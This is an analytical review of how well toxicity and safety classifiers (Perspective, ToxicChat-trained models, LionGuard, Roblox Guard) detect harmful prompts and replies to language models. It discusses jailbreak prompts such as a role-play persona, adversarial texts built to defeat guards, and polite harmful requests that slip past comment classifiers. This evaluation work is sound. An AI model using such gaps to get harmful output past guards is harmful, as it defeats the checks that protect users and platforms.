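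Jailbreaks make up about a quarter of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, and it's debatable whether they should count as toxic. In one example, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be an unrestricted bot called Peebo. A provider may want to block this, but the user hasn't yet asked for anything harmful. Comment datasets contain no prompts like this, but that is hardly a flaw in them.

The published figures give a rough estimate of recall without jailbreaks. If jailbreaks were also a quarter of the toxic prompts in the test half, the Jigsaw classifier caught about 24% of the other toxic prompts, and the classifier trained on ToxicChat caught about 64%. Perspective's recall would rise only from 2.7% to about 3%. The gap is almost as large without jailbreaks.

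The classifier trained on ToxiGen's model-written hateful statements caught 80% of jailbreaks, but it also flagged about 1,100 prompts, roughly four-fifths of them wrongly. The high catch rate may not reflect transfer, because jailbreak prompts tend to be long and strange, and a classifier that flags freely may catch them for that reason alone. ToxiGen also contains implicit hate by design, so training on it may have taught the classifier to flag harmful text that has no swear words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

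ToxicChat also tested whether Vicuna's reply helps reveal a toxic prompt, since a chatbot that begins by apologising has probably received an objectionable request. The classifier got an F1 of 0.721 when trained on prompts alone, 0.633 on replies alone and 0.726 on both, so adding the replies barely helped. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' finding that replies and prompts have to be read together, because they were judging whether the reply was unsafe, while ToxicChat's labels describe the prompt.

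### What the annotators meant by toxic

The annotators based their labels on a definition of offensive tweets from *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019). The definition covers open or veiled insults and threats, as well as swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. One of the example tweets celebrates the end of a terrible experience and counts as offensive only because it contains a swear word.

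Applied strictly, this definition would make ToxicChat another test of rudeness. It would count swearing at a spreadsheet as toxic but not a polite request for a forged invoice. The comment classifiers would then have been tested on the task they were trained for, and their poor scores would be an even more serious failure.

The annotators evidently didn't apply it strictly. They counted jailbreaks, and the blog post gives the example "Could you please provide an IQ ranking based on people's races?", which contains no insult or profanity. Hu and colleagues' detector wrongly scored the prompt "Provide the best version of Walter whites recipe" as harmless. The prompt refers to a television character who makes methamphetamine. *ToxicChat*'s appendix says only that toxicity includes offensiveness, sexism, hateful speech and "some other undesired content".

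This doesn't show how the annotators treated requests for help with fraud or hacking, or how many such requests the sample contained. If they usually let these requests pass, a comment classifier that also let them pass was scored as correct. The measured gap would then be smaller than the gap for harmful requests. For the same reason, ToxicChat can't be used to test the prediction that classifiers trained on comments transfer better to hate than to requests for help with wrongdoing.

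ToxicChat partly supports the prediction that comment classifiers miss polite requests, since the Jigsaw classifier and Perspective both had very low recall on prompts that often contained no abuse.

### What Perspective's filter could hide

ToxicChat used a comment classifier, Perspective, to help label its data, which is risky because the dataset tests comment classifiers. Any toxic prompt that Perspective scored below 0.037 was labeled non-toxic by default. Other comment classifiers would probably miss these prompts too, so the filter makes the gap look smaller than it is.

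The filter's misses probably have little effect on measured recall. The filter missed one of 48 toxic prompts in the trial, and even allowing for the small sample, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 11%. At that rate, it would have missed about 60 toxic prompts in the first stage. If half of them were in the test half and the Jigsaw classifier missed them all, its recall would drop from 19% to about 18%.

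The second stage also seems to have had no filter. About 18% of the prompts that passed the filter were toxic. If all 5,687 human-labelled prompts had passed it, more than 1,000 would have been toxic, but the dataset has only about 720 toxic prompts.

However, this reassurance depends on the annotators' definition of toxicity. The trial shows that Perspective rarely missed what these annotators considered toxic. If they would have called a calm question about how to launder money non-toxic, the trial would not have counted it as a miss. The definition could therefore exclude many more harmful requests than the filter did.

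### One website in April 2023

The prompts come from a single demo over two weeks, and the researchers acknowledge that users of larger services such as ChatGPT may behave differently. Visitors to a new, free chatbot with no account to lose have more reason than usual to test what they can make it say. If they sent more jailbreaks than ordinary users do, the sample understates how well comment classifiers would perform elsewhere, though the rough correction above suggests the effect is modest.

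The timing of the sample may also matter. In *WildChat*'s ChatGPT logs from April and May 2023, classifiers flagged a larger share of chatbot replies than of user messages as toxic, and the share of flagged replies fell steadily afterwards. A later two-week sample would have contained a different mix, and comment classifiers might have performed better or worse on it.

The restriction to English probably understates the gap. The best-known comment datasets are in English, so someone building a guard for another language would usually start with less suitable data.

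Zeng and colleagues found that later messages contain more insults, which comment classifiers detect well, so keeping only first messages makes these classifiers look worse. But it also makes them look better by excluding follow-ups such as "Tell me more", which they would miss. Dropping messages of one or two words removed some easily detected insults too, which slightly overstates the gap.

### The advantage of training at home

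The best-performing classifier was the only one trained on data from the same website, two-week period and four annotators as the test set. Some of its lead must come from learning those annotators' habits, such as how explicit a romantic story could be before they labeled it toxic. Its lead would therefore be smaller on a new set of prompts from another assistant.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces a guard based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and trains three versions of it, each on a different dataset. On ToxicChat, the version trained on ToxicChat got an F1 of 0.837. That was 0.13 to 0.14 higher than the versions trained on Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, two datasets made specifically for guards, which got 0.704 and 0.693. On each of those two datasets, the version trained on that dataset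 also scored highest.

Hu and colleagues found a similar drop in performance between two collections of real prompts. Their detector uses the probabilities that a chatbot assigns to the first word of its reply, which indicate how likely the chatbot is to refuse. When tested on ToxicChat, the detector had an AUPRC of 0.913 if trained on ToxicChat and 0.796 if trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose prompts came from the same group of demos. When tested on LMSYS-Chat-1M, it lost only 0.02 by being trained on ToxicChat instead.

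The losses from training on other prompt datasets are about a third as large as the 0.44 loss from training on Jigsaw comments. If this comparison is fair, most of the Jigsaw loss reflects a weakness of comments, and the rest would occur with any outside dataset. The comparison is rough because the later studies used much larger models, which have learned more before fine-tuning and may depend less on where their fine-tuning data came from. Training the eight-billion-parameter guard on Jigsaw comments would show how much of the comments' disadvantage remains in a larger model.

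Copied prompts may have added to the advantage of the classifier trained on ToxicChat. People share jailbreaks online, and *WildChat* counts how often users sent well-known ones. If copies of a jailbreak were in both the training and test halves of ToxicChat, the classifier could recognise the text without learning anything general. Hu and colleagues grouped similar prompts before splitting their LMSYS data to avoid this problem. *ToxicChat* used a random split, and its classifier caught 83.5% of jailbreaks compared with 68.7% of toxic prompts overall, which fits this explanation.

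Cutting the datasets to similar sizes also put the comments at a disadvantage. In the ConvAbuse experiments, BERT did better when it trained on the full set of Wikipedia comments. The experiment compares the two kinds of data fairly, but it doesn't quite match the choice developers face, because they can download all the Jigsaw comments for free, whereas real prompts are scarce.

These limits suggest that 0.44 overestimates how much performance a builder would lose by using comments to develop a toxicity detector for a new assistant. It could easily underestimate the loss for detecting harmful requests in general, because of how the annotators defined toxicity.

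### Later versions and new labels

The labels have changed slightly since the first release. By the October 2023 blog post, the share of toxic prompts had risen from 7.10% to 7.18% and the share of jailbreaks from 1.75% to 1.78%, although the results tables stayed the same. Researchers now mostly use the January 2024 version, ToxicChat0124.

Hu and colleagues count 746 toxic prompts across both halves, including 204 jailbreaks, and their count for the test half matches the January version's. These totals would make 7.3% of the prompts toxic and 2.0% jailbreaks. The first version had about 720 toxic prompts and 180 jailbreaks, so scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable, but a few dozen changed labels can't explain a gap of 0.44.

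*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) adds to ToxicChat's labels by marking the individual words that make each toxic prompt unsafe, so that a guard model can learn to explain its decisions. These words are easy to mark in a comment that contains a slur, but harder to mark in the request for Walter White's recipe, because no single word in it is unsafe.

The dataset also has a reputation for being noisy. *CourtGuard* reports that no system it compared got an F1 above 0.58 on a sample of 270 ToxicChat items, although many scored above 0.80 on other benchmarks. This reputation may partly come from a misunderstanding of what the labels are for. CourtGuard judges whether a chatbot's reply breaks a policy, while ToxicChat's labels describe the user's message. When a chatbot declines a toxic prompt, a system's correct verdict that the reply is safe doesn't match the label.

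Mo and colleagues relabelled 4,984 ToxicChat items for GuardZoo, a benchmark that combines nine datasets under 15 categories of harm, including cyberattacks. Three language models from different companies labelled every item, and human annotators decided the items on which the models disagreed. Across all nine datasets, the models agreed fully on 62% of items. Mo and colleagues don't report how many of ToxicChat's original labels they overturned, which would have been a useful measure of how much the tweet definition had misled the first annotators.

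Mo and colleagues held back the ToxicChat items and OpenAI's 2022 test set to test guards trained on the other seven datasets. Llama Guard 3, for instance, fell from an F1 of 0.90 on familiar sources to 0.66 on the held-out ones. Differences in labelling rules can't explain that drop, because the same new rules applied to every dataset. A smaller share of harmful items in the held-out sets might explain much of it, because the guard's accuracy fell only from 88% to 85%. The team tested guards on the new labels but did not test comment classifiers. Running the Jigsaw-trained model on the relabelled ToxicChat items would show how much of the original gap depended on a definition written for tweets.

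## Perspective API as the standard measure of toxicity in language models

Perspective API caught only 2.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, but language model researchers have mostly used it to score text that models write. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who leads engineering and product at Jigsaw, says the team had conversations between people in mind when it launched the tool in 2017. Language model developers, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, then adopted it.

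### What a score means

Perspective gives a text a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity and, on request, for attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute in the comment. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that the score measures certainty rather than severity. A mild but obvious insult may therefore score higher than a veiled death threat.

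The likelihood also depends on where the text comes from. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that a score $s$ is an accurate probability in that dataset, and that toxic and harmless texts each get the same spread of scores elsewhere. In a source with base rate $b$, the probability that a text with score $s$ is toxic is then

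$$P = \frac{sb}{sb + (1-s)(1-b)}$$

A text that scores 0.9 is 90% likely to be toxic if it comes from the balanced dataset, but only 16% likely if it comes from a model whose output is toxic 2% of the time.

Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. Many comments are shorter than that, but an assistant's answer is often longer. Anything after roughly the first 80 words would not affect the score.

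### RealToxicityPrompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the test that made Perspective a standard tool for evaluating language models. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective. They kept 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, cut each one in half, and used the first half as a prompt. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A language model then generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scored them all.

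The main metric, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{1 \le j \le 25} T(c_{ij})$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts and $T(c_{ij})$ is the toxicity score of the $j$th continuation of prompt $i$. A second metric is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic ones. Half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. The other four models tested had similar results.

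Gehman and colleagues concluded that language models could produce toxic text even from innocuous prompts, and that no prevention method they tried was failsafe. GPT-3's figure of one in two is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt is toxic. If all the non-toxic prompts were equally risky, a 2.7% chance of toxicity in each continuation would be enough to produce that figure.

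None of these prompts contains a request. The test imitates autocomplete, and the models tested only continued text. Developers in 2020 had good reason to worry that such a model would finish an ordinary sentence with a slur, and the test measured that risk fairly directly.

The test stayed in use as the models changed. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, reports results on 10,000 of the prompts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a public comparison of models, included the test and also used Perspective to score text from its other main tasks. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, still used the prompts and scored the responses with Perspective.

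### Agreement with human readers

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own judgments of 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2. Agreement was 88% on the web documents and 80% on GPT-2's text, so the tool was less accurate on machine-written text but still usable.

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran a more demanding check. They made a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic by removing training documents that Perspective had scored above a threshold, filtering the model's output with another classifier, or doing both. With the strictest filtering of both kinds, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% to 1%. They then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per version of the model, including extra high-scoring ones because these had become rare.

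The human ratings fell too, and on average ranked the versions in much the same order as Perspective did, so Perspective was a reasonable guide to whether a change had made the model less toxic. But when the most heavily filtered models produced continuations that scored above 0.75, most were false alarms. The formula above predicts something like this, because a high score is weaker evidence when toxic text is rare.

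Some of the false alarms involved the word "gay", which appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model trained with the strictest filter. Perspective also rated this model as more toxic after prompts in African American English than after other tweets (22% of prompts against 14%), but human raters found no clear difference.

### The 241 papers

For their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques, and the researchers sorted the rest by what they used the tool for:

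| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| A baseline to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective without always announcing it, which made results from different dates hard to compare. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, although not a word of the prompts had changed. (The paper calls this a 49% decrease, but its counts give 46%.)

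They also rescored text from the 37 models in HELM, which was only about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Such a large jump from a small change shows that many models had similar shares, so the ranking had never been very informative in that range. The top-ranked models, which had the least toxic output, hardly moved.

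More seriously, some papers copied old scores for existing methods and compared them with new scores for their own. A new method could appear to reduce toxicity just because Perspective had become more lenient. Pozzobon and colleagues found that one recently published method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when they rescored the same text. They recommend rescoring everything in a comparison and recording the date.

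Hartmann and colleagues also object to circular evaluation, in which developers use Perspective both to build a model and to evaluate it. Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective to filter their training data because it most closely matched the measure they would use for evaluation. If Perspective wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, filtering with it removes harmless text in that dialect from the training data. The resulting model then rarely produces the dialect and gets a better score as a result.

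The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues used kept only 22% of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its predictions worsened most for text about marginalised groups and for tweets in African American English. In the interview with Tech Brew, Vasserman similarly warns that developers who remove too much toxic text can also remove discussion of the people it targets.

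The review is a position paper arguing for publicly governed measurement tools. It acknowledges that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it. Many of the review's criticisms probably apply to closed competitors too. The evidence on rescoring is still strong, because the text was identical each time.

### HateBench

Most of this work concerns models that only continued text. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether hate speech detectors also work on text from chatbots. They wrote six simple prompts, three negative and three positive or neutral, and applied each to 34 identity groups. Six models answered every prompt three times without a jailbreak and three times under each of two jailbreaks, which gave 11,016 replies. Three of the researchers labelled the replies, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.846. After they removed refusals,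 3,641 hateful and 4,197 non-hateful replies remained.

The table gives macro F1 for five of the eight detectors. The last column is for posts that people wrote on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

| Detector | All model replies | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate (trained on tweets) | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
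| LFTW (from Meta) | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| Detoxify (original version) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |

For hate speech, social media data seems to have been a good proxy for model output. A detector trained on tweets scored highest, and all five detectors did better on the models' replies than on human posts. This may be partly because the models had to say something negative or positive about a named group, which produced unusually plain examples.

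Shen and colleagues conclude from the GPT-4 results that detectors are less effective on newer models. For Perspective, almost all of the decline came from false alarms. It correctly classified only 46.3% of GPT-4's non-hateful replies, compared with 81.5% of GPT-3.5's. It caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful replies, a figure calculated from its F1 score. The researchers found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful replies, some of them enthusiastic compliments, and in 17% of GPT-3.5's.

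Most of the replies in the dataset came from jailbroken models, which may explain the swearing. An assistant in normal use rarely uses expletives to praise a group of people, so Perspective's false-alarm rate on ordinary GPT-4 output could well be lower. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the study can't show how well these detectors would work on current ones.

### A polite answer to a harmful request

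HateBench asked models for statements about groups of people, so a harmful reply was also a hateful one. When a user asks for help with a crime, a harmful reply can be entirely polite, so its toxicity score is very weak evidence of whether the model helped.

The clearest evidence comes from Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SimpleSafetyTests*. They wrote 100 blunt requests, such as one for a working phishing email, covering suicide and self-harm, physical harm, illegal items, fraud and child abuse. They tested 15 models on every request, with and without an instruction to be safe. Three trained annotators read all 3,000 replies and judged 608 unsafe. All three agreed on 92% of the replies.

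Flagging every reply with a Perspective attribute score above 0.5 gave the right verdict 72% of the time. Calling every reply safe would have been right 80% of the time. GPT-4, when prompted to judge the replies, was right 89% of the time.

With 72% accuracy, Perspective must also have flagged many safe replies. It misclassified roughly 840 replies, but only 608 replies in the whole set were unsafe, so more than 200 of its errors must have been false alarms. Vidgen and colleagues note that some safe replies explained the danger of a request or offered the user support. A reply like that has to mention suicide or abuse, which may have been enough to raise its score, while working instructions for a fraud need not contain any upsetting words.

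*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) lists texts on which Perspective and Llama Guard disagreed most. One is a model's continuation of an advertisement for marijuana seeds, which Llama Guard scored at 0.93 and Perspective at 0.08. Neither score is a mistake by its own classifier's standard, because the text is polite but advertises drugs. The list contains only extreme cases, so it doesn't show how often the two classifiers disagree.

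This makes average toxicity a poor way to grade replies to jailbreaks, but *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* used it for that purpose. Most of the models it tested had low scores, which it interprets as a sign that developers are generally good at minimising toxic output. That may be true, but a model that refuses every jailbreak and a model that answers every one in a pleasant tone could both average close to 0. *GLaM* gave empty continuations a score of 0 because they could represent a chatbot refusing to respond.

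Counting refusals separately helps a little. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) tested how ChatGPT wrote when told to play various characters and reported how often it responded, using a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" to detect refusals. This method distinguishes answers from refusals, but it doesn't measure whether an answer about fraud is useful.

### What the measure was good for

Perspective was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and required no expertise to use. The ChatGPT study used it to score more than half a million texts, far too many for human raters. HELM chose Perspective over newer detectors with better results because other people had studied it so thoroughly that its limits were well known. That is a sensible reason to choose a measure, provided that people who use the results remember those limits.

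For rude or hateful output, those limits were tolerable. Perspective's scores agreed with readers' judgments on most of GPT-2's text and broadly tracked DeepMind's human ratings. In HateBench, it performed nearly as well as the best detectors. Its scores were also consistent, as long as the researcher scored everything at about the same time. A developer could get a useful answer in an afternoon about whether a new version of a model was more abusive than the last.

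Using the toxicity score as a measure of safety was a mistake. Hartmann and colleagues found papers framed as studies of language model safety that relied on the score without mentioning the difference between toxicity and safety. That difference was fairly small for models that only completed sentences. It grew as models became able to give competent help, but developers could not have detected this from the score.

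### Closure and replacements

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective on December 31, 2026 because there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. It isn't offering help with moving to another service. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend that customers switch to general language models, which they describe as more flexible and cheaper.

Researchers have a harder problem than forum owners because they need to compare new results with old ones. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed record for checking earlier work. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers used alongside human labels.

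They also set out ten requirements for a successor. The technical ones include a citable version number, a statement of what the tool measures and where it doesn't apply, and scores that reflect how much readers disagree. The others concern governance and include independence from the companies whose models the tool evaluates, outside audits, and funding from several institutions.

None of the existing classifiers Hartmann and colleagues considered meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity from its training data. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name developers use to call it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users supply their own definition of harm in a prompt, but Hartmann and colleagues object that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked Perspective's.

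Most of these requirements would produce a better measure of toxicity, but that measure still wouldn't detect a polite answer to a harmful request. The requirement to state where a measure stops applying would have helped most, because it would have discouraged people from grading jailbreaks with a comment classifier.

The archive can't score new text. From January 2027, comparing a new model's toxicity with an older one's will require running both models' output through another classifier, which is possible only if the older output is still available. HELM published all of its models' text, so comparisons with those models will still be possible.

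## LionGuard and Roblox Guard: classifiers meant for both communities and assistants

Unlike Jigsaw, GovTech (the Singapore government's technology agency) and Roblox (a gaming platform with user chat) built their classifiers for language models from the start. Both had good reason to reuse what they knew about online communities. GovTech trained its LionGuard classifiers mostly on forum comments, while Roblox used its community rules but none of its users' chat.

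### Dialect as a reason to use forums

Many people in Singapore write Singlish, a creole that mixes English with words from Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Hokkien. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of "ceca", a slur for Indian nationals from the initials of a trade agreement. A classifier trained on American comments is unlikely to recognise it. Slang can also cause false alarms. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that most guards flag "jump down MRT track" as self-harm, though it is a common way to express frustration in Singapore (the MRT is the city's rail network).

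If comments are a good proxy for requests in any setting, they should be for Singlish. A slur means much the same in a request as in a comment, and forums are an obvious source of Singlish because people write there roughly as they talk. Labelled Singlish requests to assistants would be better, but a small country probably has few of them.

### LionGuard

Foo and Khoo collected 8.9 million comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on the Singaporean forum HardwareZone and three Singapore communities on Reddit. Most were harmless, so the researchers took 69,000 comments from threads that discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words, and another 69,000 at random from the rest.

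Three language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2) labelled every comment under seven categories, using a prompt that explained common Singlish slang. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Llama 2, because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. To train the main safe-or-unsafe classifier, they kept only the 99,597 comments on which the three models agreed.

The models agreed that 8,375 comments were unsafe, and 87% of these carried the label "toxic", meaning rude, disrespectful or profane. Only 147 comments received the label for encouraging public harm, which covers vice and organised crime. LionGuard therefore learned mainly to detect rudeness, as most comment classifiers do.

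As a check, 95 crowd workers labelled about 12,000 of the comments, with three workers per comment. All three agreed on only 52.9% of the comments. The workers and the models matched on 94.1% of the comments where both groups were unanimous, but these make up little more than a quarter of the sample, and the check provides almost no evidence about the disputed comments.

LionGuard had an AUPRC of 0.819 on the safe-or-unsafe task, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.588 for Perspective and 0.459 for Llama Guard. The paper's headline gain of 14% is the 0.144 difference between LionGuard and OpenAI's tool. Its other headline figure, "up to 51%", is the largest gap in any single category. It comes from violence, where LionGuard scored 0.514, OpenAI's tool 0.137 and Llama Guard 0.005. The 14% is more dependable, because the dataset has only 153 violent comments and the test portion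 probably had about 23 of them.

At a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard caught 81% of the unsafe comments with a precision of 0.63. OpenAI's tool caught 56% with a precision of 0.74. LionGuard's higher recall therefore came with more false alarms.

Foo and Khoo present LionGuard as a guard against unsafe language model output, but they tested it on comments. The test set was 15% of the same collection used for training, with labels from the same three models, and it contained no requests to an assistant or replies from one. The result is good evidence that training on local comments helps a classifier judge other local comments, but it can't show whether LionGuard would detect unsafe output from a language model.

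### LionGuard 2

The second version, *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), had to screen both users' messages and assistants' replies. It kept forum comments as the main source but added text that looks more like what a guard receives.

| Training source | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Local forum comments | 20,333 | 77.6% |
| Text from WildGuard's training set | 2,558 | 9.8% |
| Local comments rewritten as requests | 2,098 | 8.0% |
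| Reddit posts about suicide | 924 | 3.5% |
| Titles of adult videos | 294 | 1.1% |

Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn comments into questions or commands for a chatbot while keeping their tone and any harmful content. In one example, a comment calling someone's advice garbage becomes a question about how to scold a colleague for bad advice. They wanted a broader range of styles, and this is an easy way to get one. But the subjects of the requests still come from the forum, so if nobody on HardwareZone discusses forging invoices, rewriting its comments won't produce a request for a forged invoice.

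The categories changed too. The new list omits "toxic" and has a category for misconduct, with one level for socially unacceptable behaviour and another for illegal activity. After comparing six language models with six human annotators, the researchers used three newer models to label the texts.

Adding data from conversations with assistants didn't always help. The researchers dropped Aegis 2.0, a collection of such conversations, and a set of hateful comments because each lowered their test scores. Machine translation did worse: when they added Malay and Tamil translations of the Singlish texts, F1 on one Tamil test was 0.231, compared with 0.665 for the final classifier, which was trained without translated text. The researchers suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity or got the context wrong. This supports using text that local people wrote, even on a forum.

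### How LionGuard 2 scored

Tan and colleagues tested the classifier on 17 datasets. The table gives F1 scores for eight of them, using the Singlish version of any dataset that has several languages. In the first four rows, the original LionGuard column shows scores for a revised version, 1.1.

| Test set | Contents | LionGuard | LionGuard 2 | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
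| Internal test | Comments, some rewritten | 0.537 | 0.770 | 0.547 | 0.271 |
| RabakBench | Comments, rewritten comments and adversarial texts | 0.584 | 0.881 | 0.640 | 0.552 |
| SGHateCheck | Test sentences for hate speech | 0.455 | 0.988 | 0.896 | 0.859 |
| SGToxicGuard | Hateful text | 0.242 | 0.997 | 0.773 | 0.947 |
| BeaverTails | Questions and model replies | 0.350 | 0.737 | 0.654 | 0.682 |
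| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | 0.316 | 0.737 | 0.453 | 0.625 |
| OpenAI's 2022 test set | Web and model-written text | 0.558 | 0.705 | 0.771 | 0.822 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt harmful requests | 0.347 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.876 |

RabakBench gave LionGuard 2 several advantages, which makes its excellent-looking Singapore results less convincing. The benchmark and LionGuard 2's training data both draw on local web forums, and the same three language models labeled both. Chua and colleagues also generated some of the benchmark's texts specifically to defeat five guards, which included OpenAI's tool, Llama Guard 3 and the first LionGuard but not LionGuard 2.

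RabakBench also has a very high share of unsafe texts, 76.6%. A guard that flagged every text would get an F1 of 0.87, almost the same as LionGuard 2's 0.881. LionGuard 2 may well be much more selective, but we can't tell from its F1 score. Chua and colleagues later found that some general guards reach about 0.8 on the Singlish texts, so local training seems less essential than the comparison with OpenAI's tool suggests.

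A pilot experiment gives better evidence that forum text helps. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on about 31,000 Singlish texts, which raised its F1 on RabakBench from 0.552 to 0.898. Since the base model was the same, the Singlish training must explain the improvement. Some of the improvement could still come from the model flagging more texts overall, which this test rewards.

SimpleSafetyTests is more informative about requests. Its 100 prompts are all harmful, and they are plain requests for things like help with fraud or self-harm. The first LionGuard, which was trained almost entirely on comments, had an F1 of 0.347, which means it caught 21 of them. LionGuard 2 caught all 100, but the set has no harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would do equally well.

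This improvement may not come from the added requests alone, because the two versions also use different embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and LionGuard is a small classifier that works from those numbers. When Tan and colleagues replaced the embedding model in LionGuard 2 with the next best of six on RabakBench, LionGuard 2's F1 on the Singlish texts fell from 0.881 to 0.642. The different embedding models could therefore account for much of the difference between the two versions.

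Tan and colleagues compared training sources within one design. Training on Singapore comments alone gave an average F1 of 0.803, training on public English datasets alone gave 0.453, and training on both gave 0.815. This is the strongest result in favour of comments as training data, since adding the English datasets raised the score by only 0.012. However, the researchers don't say which test sets went into the average. Eight of their twelve public Singapore sets concern hate speech, which a classifier trained on comments should detect well. They also don't report how the comments-only version scored on SORRY-Bench or SimpleSafetyTests, which would show whether it can recognise requests for harmful help.

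### An outside test on prompts

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, included LionGuard 2 in a comparison of guards for Southeast Asia. They object that RabakBench mostly reflects people talking to each other, and built their own test from prompts to assistants and the assistants' replies. Their test has no Singlish and covers several languages that LionGuard 2 doesn't support, so the English results are the fairest for judging LionGuard 2.

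On 600 general English prompts, LionGuard 2 had an AUPRC of 0.856, slightly below OpenAI's tool at 0.880 and well below Llama Guard 3 at 0.939. It is therefore a usable prompt classifier outside its own dialect, even though its trainable part has fewer than a million parameters. It did worse on assistants' replies to those prompts, scoring 0.739 against Llama Guard 3's 0.921. On prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics, LionGuard 2 scored 0.958, OpenAI's tool 0.953 and Llama Guard 3 0.973.

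LionGuard 2 scores far above Llama Guard 3 on RabakBench but below it on this test. The change from Singlish to standard English may explain the reversal just as well as the change from comments to prompts. A Singlish version of this test would separate the two effects. For now, a government service whose users write in Singlish has good reason to use LionGuard 2, but one whose users write in standard English would probably do better with a general guard.

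LionGuard 2 runs on AI Guardian, a Singapore government platform. Thian's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* describes it as available to government systems through an API. Tan and colleagues plan to monitor it there and retrain it as needed. They published its speed but no precision or recall on the messages it screens, so nobody outside GovTech can compare its test scores with its performance in use.

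### Roblox Guard's policy as an input

Roblox built its guard for a service that lets game developers generate text with a language model, such as dialogue for a game character. The guard checks both the player's message and the generated reply. Roblox has strict rules about what its users may say to each other, and it wanted to apply similar rules to the model.

Most guards learn a fixed list of forbidden categories during training, so a provider that changes the list has to retrain them. Roblox Guard 1.0 was instead trained to take the list as input each time it judges a message (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025, *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*). The developer writes a template containing the categories, and software inserts the user's message and the reply before sending it to the guard, which generates a verdict. The same guard could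 judge a conversation about dating safe under the policy of an app for adults and unsafe under the policy of a game for children.

This also helps with training on several datasets at once. Conflicting labels had probably hurt the classifier trained on pooled data in the ToxicChat experiments. Nandwana and colleagues kept each dataset's own categories and put them in the input, so the model could learn that the right label depends on the policy. They added written explanations to many examples and varied whether the explanation, verdict or category came first so that the model wouldn't depend on one format.

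The training set has 384,233 examples. Slightly more than half come from Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails, three public collections made for judging language models. The rest are synthetic. One language model used Roblox's policy to write adversarial requests intended to violate it, three others answered them, and further models labelled the results.

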